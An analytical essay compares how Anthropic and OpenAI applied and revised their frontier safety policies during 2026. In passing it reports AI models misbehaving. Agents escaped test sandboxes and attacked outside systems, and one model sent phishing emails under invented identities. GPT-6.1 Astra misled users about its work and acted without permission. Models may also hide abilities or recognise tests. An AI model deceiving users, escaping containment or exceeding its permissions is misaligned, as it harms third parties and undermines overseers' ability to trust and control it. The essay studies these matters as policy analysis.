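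That continuity is weaker evidence than it appears. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) closely followed the earlier report on Opus 4.6, including many of its headings, so much of the first assessment under the new policy came from one prepared under the old policy. Anthropic had also never committed to pause based on its sabotage assessment, so Karnofsky's account gives little reason to expect a jump there.

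The February report also rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed that section and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. The same review described problems with the staff survey, and those problems had persisted after Anthropic removed the triggers. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response to its criticism. So Anthropic published an overconfident finding in the first weeks under the new policy, even though such a finding no longer carried the consequences Karnofsky had blamed, and METR, an outside reviewer, got it to reconsider.

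### Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

The new policy requires extra analysis between Risk Reports when a much more capable model arrives. On 7 April Anthropic published such an analysis, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for Claude Mythos Preview. The update examined, among other abilities, whether the model could keep secrets and whether it could reason in ways that people can't follow. A model would need those abilities to mislead its assessors, so Anthropic was at least looking where evidence of danger was likely to be.

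The weapons finding two months later is more revealing. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

Two weeks earlier, that threshold still included whether a model could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, and Mythos 5 appears to fit that description almost exactly. It might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which also required a potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, Anthropic could say that the model gave serious help but could not replace a leading specialist.

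Karnofsky's account explains Anthropic's statement about uplift but not its conclusion about the threshold. The statement is much plainer than what Anthropic wrote about Opus 4.6, when it recorded "a substantial degree of uncertainty" and kept its rule-out. Anthropic no longer had to fear that such an admission would stop the company, though a stronger model may also have made the danger harder to miss. But finding that the threshold had been crossed no longer threatened to stop the company either. If assessors had been avoiding that finding mainly because it might force a pause, they should now have been readier to make it.

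Anthropic says it changed the wording to match the threat more closely. That may be true, since a team that already has experts can get a lot of help from a model and still lack the one specialist it needs. But when a company rewrites a threshold shortly before a model might have reached it, outsiders can't tell whether the assessors found less danger or just applied a different threshold.

### What the August Risk Report admitted

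The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, a category previously called sabotage, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog rud.is, notes that the rating for non-novel weapons also worsened.

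The same blog describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low". But METR's review gives the February rating as "very low", so Anthropic seems to have become more worried about this risk too.

Painter had feared that models would become more dangerous while the conclusions about them barely changed. Here the ratings did rise, from "very low" to "low", though this shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size. The ratings for single models also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

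The argument about misalignment also became easier to inspect. In February, Anthropic had reported "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in a heading. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models have some known misalignment and argues that the expected harm is low. It separately considers the possibility of severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, but thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists, so a reader can accept the first judgement and still worry about the second. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that its models may be better at hiding their abilities, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

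The most embarrassing disclosure, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that the ASL-3 classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

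iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, explains how the gap stayed hidden. A setting intended for Anthropic's own staff had turned off the logging along with the filters, so nothing reached the monitoring systems. When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations. The search flagged 1,197 of them, about one in 110,000, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. It also said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

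In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It could have been sincere and still wrong, because it didn't know to look there. Keeping or removing a trigger would not have corrected that omission.

The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports and that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to. He made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. He may have overstated how much of the disclosure was voluntary, since the policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards that the last one described. Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy, but an eleven-month gap would almost certainly qualify.

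Karnofsky's argument may apply here too. Under the old policy, the gap would have meant that Anthropic had released models without the full safeguards it said were in place, so anyone reporting it would have been reporting a broken promise. In August, the gap was a serious failure, but Anthropic could explain it in a long document that already had a place for such failures. The new format probably made the admission easier, although Anthropic had also disclosed smaller lapses under the old policy in 2024.

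The report also includes Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's assessment. According to iXBT, Anthropic gave the model internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the report was. The review called the report mostly frank but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. It also noted that the mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

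Anthropic published a reviewer's complaint that its report was too reassuring, which few companies do. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, and readers still didn't learn about the missing incident. Publishing the objection alongside the section it criticized was more candid than leaving it out, but if Anthropic agreed that the section was too reassuring, rewriting it would have been more useful.

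### Whether AI progress has doubled

The automated research threshold is the only one that could still lead to delay if crossed. In August Anthropic found that its models had not crossed it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident than before, partly because its models had reached the top of the scale on its task-based tests.

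A post on LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, adds that the Risk Report shows capabilities improving at a rising rate, but short of the doubling set in the policy. By Anthropic's own estimates, the July revision probably didn't change the result, because if AI had not doubled the speed of the company's research, its models would most likely have fallen short of the April threshold too.

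METR checked this in the autumn with much better access than most outsiders get. It saw a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning.

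A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the study. She wrote that, based on her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

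This is another grey zone, because a range of 1.3 to 3 includes both a modest acceleration and one well past the threshold. Under the old burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to act as if the models had crossed the threshold, whereas now it can wait until it is convinced that they have. METR's findings suggest that "we can't tell" would have described the evidence better than "not met", though they don't show that Anthropic's August conclusion was dishonest.

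Published estimates were also approaching the threshold. Mowshowitz recalls that the Opus 5.5 system card in September gave a speedup of 1.5 times or more. A later system card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7, and including unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the upward trend was clear. Anthropic had published much of this itself, and in September it also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports.

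So Anthropic was fairly open about the evidence and more guarded about the conclusion. Karnofsky's account predicts that combination, since only the conclusion could still oblige the company to act. A commercial motive would produce it too, because figures showing rapid progress impress customers and investors, while a formal finding that AI has begun to accelerate its own development might attract regulators.

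ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the response of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. If that analysis finds that the threshold has been crossed, it will be Anthropic's first finding since February that could lead to a delay.

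Anthropic paused in November even though no finding required it to, which complicates any explanation based on avoiding delay. The company was evidently willing to accept some of the disadvantages of stopping, but it may have been less willing to have the timing depend on an assessment.

### What a worse finding would have required

| Models and date | Anthropic's finding | What a worse finding would have required |
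| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, February | Sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" | No set response |
| Mythos 5, June | Significant uplift to well-resourced actors, but novel-weapons threshold not crossed | Wider ASL-3 protections and advice to policymakers |
| Opus 5, July | Risk "very low" | No set response |
| Models up to 15 July, in the August report | Misalignment risk "low" | No set response |
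| Models up to 15 July, in the August report | Research threshold not crossed, with less confidence than before | Outside review of a heavily redacted report, and delay if Anthropic had a clear lead or its competitors were demonstrably safer |
| Opus 5.5, September | Risk "low" | No set response |

Anthropic raised its risk estimates where its policy required no response to a higher estimate, and it did not declare either threshold in the table crossed. But this pattern doesn't closely match how burdensome the required responses were. The response to crossing the weapons threshold was mild, and the response to crossing the research threshold depended on conditions about competitors that Anthropic could probably have argued were not met.

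Anthropic needs board approval when it defends a high risk largely by pointing to competitors' models. This could also give assessors a reason to hold a rating down, because a company that rates its risks as low doesn't need that defence. It has probably had little influence so far, since all the ratings have been well below "high", but it will matter more as they rise.

### Other reasons to be franker

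Anthropic's models improved so much between February and August that the company would probably have expressed more concern in its reports under any policy. The share of research that Claude led rose more than 26-fold, and Anthropic had little to gain from denying a change that all its staff could see.

Outsiders were also finding problems that Anthropic would have struggled to ignore. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes tests in late July by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, Mythos 5 invented identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real software project. The Institute published its account on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report.

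Enforcement provisions of the EU's AI Act took effect at about the same time, on 2 August, and later that month the EU's AI Office asked leading developers for details of their security practices. Anthropic may have been writing for regulators as well as the public.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gives a company reason to warn investors about anything that might later hurt them. Kommersant's *Anthropic нагоняет страху* describes warnings that four of Anthropic's models had got onto the internet and broken into outside sites. These warnings did not result from the RSP. The sale also gives the company a reason to sound reassuring elsewhere, so its public statements could become less candid even as its legal documents become more so.

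Anthropic's letter to Congress about such break-ins suggests that the pressure outlasted the triggers, as critics expected. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists among critics' complaints that the company described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that description. No pause depended on the letter's wording. The example is small, and Anthropic wrote the letter in the same months as its unusually frank August report.

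## OpenAI's findings under triggers it kept

OpenAI kept its triggers when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI had tied its highest risk level to a halt in development. If assessors hold back when a finding would require a response that drastic, OpenAI's staff should have been reluctant to find that a model had reached that level. On 1 September 2026, they found that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. But OpenAI didn't stop developing Astra, and it began releasing the model two days later.

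### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new risk of severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

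| Ability | High | Required at High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Strong security, and protection against misuse before outside release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | The same, plus protection against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
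| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The model needs those safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out what the safeguards would be, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, noted at the time. The company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

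This looks as severe as the consequences Karnofsky blamed for distorting Anthropic's assessments. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard and meeting it, and it decides how demanding that standard is. An assessor who expects the company to set an achievable standard therefore has less to fear from a Critical finding.

OpenAI also treats doubt more leniently than Anthropic's old policy did. Its automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. The group can also ask for deeper research, or decide from all the evidence that the model has crossed it. OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the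 model can do. But it has no rule that a model must be treated as having crossed the threshold if doubt remains, so its assessors can say they're unsure without automatically stopping anything.

OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, make the final decisions, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can overrule the leaders. The people making the findings therefore owe their positions to the people who decide on launches, much as at Anthropic.

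OpenAI put more conditions on its escape clause than Anthropic did. Besides staying more protective than the careless competitor, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what that competitor has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. These conditions make the clause hard to use quietly, and OpenAI didn't cite competitors' models when it explained why Astra was safe to release.

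### Two designations made as a precaution

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Both designations were precautionary and were in place when OpenAI released the models.

OpenAI had prepared for both the biology and cybersecurity findings. In June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, it described plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more work with outside experts. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity.

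That post also described the cybersecurity threshold differently from the framework. It sounded harder to meet in one part, which required working attacks on unknown flaws in "well-defended systems". Another part sounded easier because a model only had to "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, whereas the framework had described automating them. Assessors could have argued at length about which description a model met. OpenAI avoided that argument by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, though critics later disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards that High requires.

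Like Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, these designations show that a company will act while uncertain about a risk when its safeguards are nearly ready, but they show little about how it would treat a finding that could stop its work.

### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra wasn't involved, but the attack made it much harder for OpenAI to play down what its next model might do.

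On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Its staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of testing. OpenAI had assessed its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

The announcement came a week or so after OpenAI reportedly reorganised the people who assess these risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and said that its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Whether or not OpenAI disbanded the team, its cybersecurity assessors were still willing to report alarming results.

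OpenAI made the full finding on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives three main kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
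- In an assessment led by experts, Astra broke into a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page that Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.
- Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, though it could reasonably have used the same results to argue for a lower rating. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's public examples involved a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. OpenAI could have called Astra a very strong High model and asked for more testing. Its choice of the less convenient rating is the best evidence in its record that a trigger need not make assessors understate danger.

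But it is unusually easy to catch them doing so in cybersecurity. Testers can check whether an attack on a browser works, whereas nobody can safely test whether a novice could release a pathogen. OpenAI had also promised in August to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and OpenAI's users would soon have been able to try it as well, so the chance of exposure was high. The finding may also have done little commercial harm, because the companies that defend computer systems want a model that is good at finding flaws.

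### What the finding cost

Most of the delays around Astra had more than one cause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, and later described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

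The August finding led more directly to some delays and extra computing. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of these jobs were still paused on 18 August. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model was used with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring increased the computing used to run the monitored models by about 20%.

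After release, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to admit more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. These restrictions would annoy some users, but OpenAI could still sell Astra to most customers, so a Critical finding hurt the company far less than a halt would have.

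OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Before 1 September it had said only that Astra might be Critical, so the duty to halt didn't clearly apply. Careful testing may have taken until then, and the company had slowed its work in the meantime. Still, because of this timing, OpenAI never had to choose between calling Astra Critical and continuing to develop it.

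Any pressure to shade the assessment would then have mainly affected the judgement about safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to check. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, though OpenAI's other defences, including filters and account monitoring, could still stop those attacks. The company had not published a figure that would count as sufficient for a Critical model.

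OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack nearby computer systems to cheat on a difficult task, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The result is reassuring about that behaviour, but OpenAI designed the test after it had already seen the failure.

A Critical finding on AI self-improvement would be a harder test of OpenAI's candour. OpenAI could reduce the danger of Astra's cybersecurity skills by limiting who used them, but that wouldn't work for a model that was dangerous because it sped up OpenAI's own research, since OpenAI would be the user.

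### No new framework before release

OpenAI seems to have released Astra under the Preparedness Framework it adopted in April 2025. In a separate document published in May 2026 to explain how it complied with new laws, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. But in a post that same day, OpenAI promised only that it "will evolve" the framework, and at the end of September it was still working on a way to codify its new practices.

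OpenAI judged Astra against essentially the same definition of Critical that it had written more than a year earlier, so outsiders could compare its evidence with a definition it hadn't adjusted for that model. This compares well with Anthropic, which changed its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before reporting on Mythos 5.

They couldn't do the same with the safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but apparently didn't. Its posts in August and September described many new protections, and OpenAI could argue that these supplied the missing standard. But it was deciding what a Critical model needed in the same weeks that it was preparing one for release. Readers therefore can't tell whether it chose the safeguards based on what the danger required or on what it could build in time.

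### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the new model was worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

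No published threshold required OpenAI to cancel the release because of these results. The framework's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. The framework could still have applied indirectly, because it requires protections against misaligned actions by a model with dangerous cybersecurity skills, but OpenAI didn't publicly cite that requirement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as an example of the company holding back a model that needed more time to meet "our safety standards". Staff may have applied an internal rule, but the public evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders used their discretion.

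This supports part of Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI's testers found something bad enough to stop a launch, and the company said so openly, although it had made no public promise about what it would do after such a finding. But OpenAI could probably bear the decision, because Astra was still new and on sale, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. It may also have had a commercial reason to make the same decision, since a model that misleads its users is a worse product.

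OpenAI stopped other work that month because a model in training got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of them. OpenAI's clearest stoppages in 2026 thus followed things its models had already done, which an assessor has much less room to interpret than a forecast of what a model might make possible.

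### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI still favours capability triggers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. But on 28 September OpenAI also proposed a requirement that wouldn't depend on finding a dangerous capability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be hard.

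Under a capability trigger, a developer that runs only weak tests may never find the danger that would oblige it to act. The proposal would change that incentive by requiring a safety case to continue, since missing tests would leave a gap in the developer's argument. But OpenAI would have to be willing to reject its own safety case, even though everyone involved would know which conclusion the company needs. Karnofsky had complained about this problem in documents written to show that a standard had been met.

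Some details of OpenAI's guidelines would make shading harder. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended keeping records of what its agents do that nobody can alter later. It also wanted developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of this awareness that would block further progress. These levels would be triggers too, though on a smaller scale than High and Critical. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't have decided whether OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra.

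On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new system, and reported that they escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. Publishing those failures was candid, and OpenAI could present them as problems it had found before an outsider did.

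By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It had also agreed to let four outside organisations carry out assessments to complement its own safety cases. But it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group is responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers. The new wording may just be loose, but if OpenAI means it literally, it has made an internal check on its findings optional.

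## Quiet changes, missed duties and disputed compliance

OpenAI's ambiguous wording about its Safety Advisory Group shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has changed a rule. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can keep it, change it openly, change it quietly or fail to meet it. Quiet changes matter for candour because a company that has weakened a requirement can then truthfully report meeting it.

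Companies also have good reasons to revise early promises about a technology that nobody understood well. Three questions help to separate honest revision from evasion. Did the company say plainly, where interested people would see it, that it was weakening a commitment? Did it publish reasons that others could check? How close was the change to a release that the old wording might have obstructed? *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments, especially near an important release. A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't prove bad faith, but bad answers to all three would be hard to excuse.

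### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

The first version of Anthropic's RSP set a three-month interval between rounds of tests and named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four departures from this policy. Three were the late tests, the missing elicitation techniques and the missing sixfold buffer. The fourth was that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Anthropic found these lapses in its own review, and outsiders could hardly have discovered them.

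Anthropic explained that it had spent the three extra days on better elicitation and that the new autonomy tasks gave a stronger assessment than the placeholders. It concluded that it should track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. The new version of the policy, released the same day, doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. The longer interval may well have been an improvement, since the old schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. But a company that reviews its compliance while rewriting its rules can easily use a lapse to argue for a looser rule.

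Anthropic also described the lapses in two ways. Its detailed list says that some tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which more people probably read, says that Anthropic might have drawn out "slightly better model performance". The announcement doesn't mention the missing buffer and assures readers that the tests still showed the models were far enough from the thresholds. The detailed list says that Anthropic's techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic hid nothing, since the announcement linked to the list, but anyone who read only the announcement got a more reassuring account.

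### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) left some future safety levels undefined and compared defining them to "building the airplane while flying it". The company promised to stay one level ahead by committing "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) points out that, before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic therefore had to publish both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds.

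When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy contained the CBRN-4 threshold but no detailed warning-sign tests. When Lovely, a freelance journalist, asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After Lovely published his article, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That correction was fair, but it didn't address the tests, which the original promise had also covered.

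The changelog at the end of Anthropic's policy also suggests a later date for the change than the spokesperson did. In the entry for 31 March 2025, seven weeks before Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise to define the next level's evaluations, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is a plain statement with a plausible reason, but the web page where Anthropic summarises its revisions doesn't mention the dropped promise. Its entry for the same date describes the new thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider them. Lovely updated his article to say that a document linked from the page did discuss the change. "Quietly" is therefore a fair description of how the web page handled the change, but less fair to the policy itself.

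A commenter below the article wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had applied ASL-3 as a precaution without finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic didn't use this defence in the replies Lovely reports. Still, a drawback of precautionary designations is that a company can get credit for acting as though a model were dangerous while denying that the model meets the condition for its other promises.

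The missing tests mattered for candour because Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. Outsiders could have compared the results with Anthropic's warning signs if it had published them in advance. Anthropic would also have found it more awkward to change those signs later, as it did with its virus-reconstruction study in February 2026.

### Which employees count as a threat

Anthropic made its other disputed change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people the standard is meant to stop, and the exception is in a footnote.

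A commenter on Lovely's article complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements, and Lovely replied that he thought this was the more significant retreat. Anthropic's web page had called the change "a minor revision".

Anthropic did publish its reasons. It thought a biological catastrophe would most likely involve many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For automated research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which wouldn't require anyone to steal the weights. Others can evaluate these arguments, but Anthropic didn't say how many employees it had excluded.

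In the changelog, Anthropic wrote only that the threats didn't warrant protection against these insiders. It didn't mention Karnofsky's doubt that such protection was feasible in the time available. If that doubt also influenced the decision, Anthropic published only the part of its reasoning that was easier to admit.

Anthropic followed its own procedure, which requires it to publish a new version before the changes take effect and to log the differences. But the procedure has no minimum notice period, so the company can change a standard days before it has to certify compliance. Alternatively, if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic met the old standard. If it didn't, changing the standard removed a shortfall that using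 interim measures would have put on record.

### Late and missing documents

Outsiders can most easily spot a breach when a company doesn't publish a document it promised. Google released its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2025 but, according to Lovely, took weeks to publish a safety report. The first version, in April, gave few details. Critics complained that the delay broke the commitments Google had made at the Seoul summit.

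They would have had more trouble finding a breach of Google's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that even a later version didn't commit Google to publishing its evaluation results. A late report can be honest, but until this one appeared, people were using the model without being able to check what Google had found. By then, a frank admission of danger would have come too late to affect the launch.

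Other companies did less. According to the same study, six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework at all. The study also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August.

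That sequence looks worse than either of Anthropic's changes, because xAI removed a threshold after a model had apparently crossed it and gave no clear justification. In xAI's defence, the thresholds came from a draft, and companies publish drafts so that they can change them. But someone who read only the final version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded an earlier limit.

### What OpenAI's framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex

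The dispute over OpenAI's compliance concerns an unchanged requirement that models rated High in cybersecurity have safeguards against their own misaligned actions as well as against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the protections against misuse for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

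The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI hadn't applied the other kind of safeguard, which is meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said the omission also broke a California law requiring developers to follow their own frameworks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a model needs these extra safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Midas argued that if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified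 it before the release.

OpenAI's reading also required it to assess the model's autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

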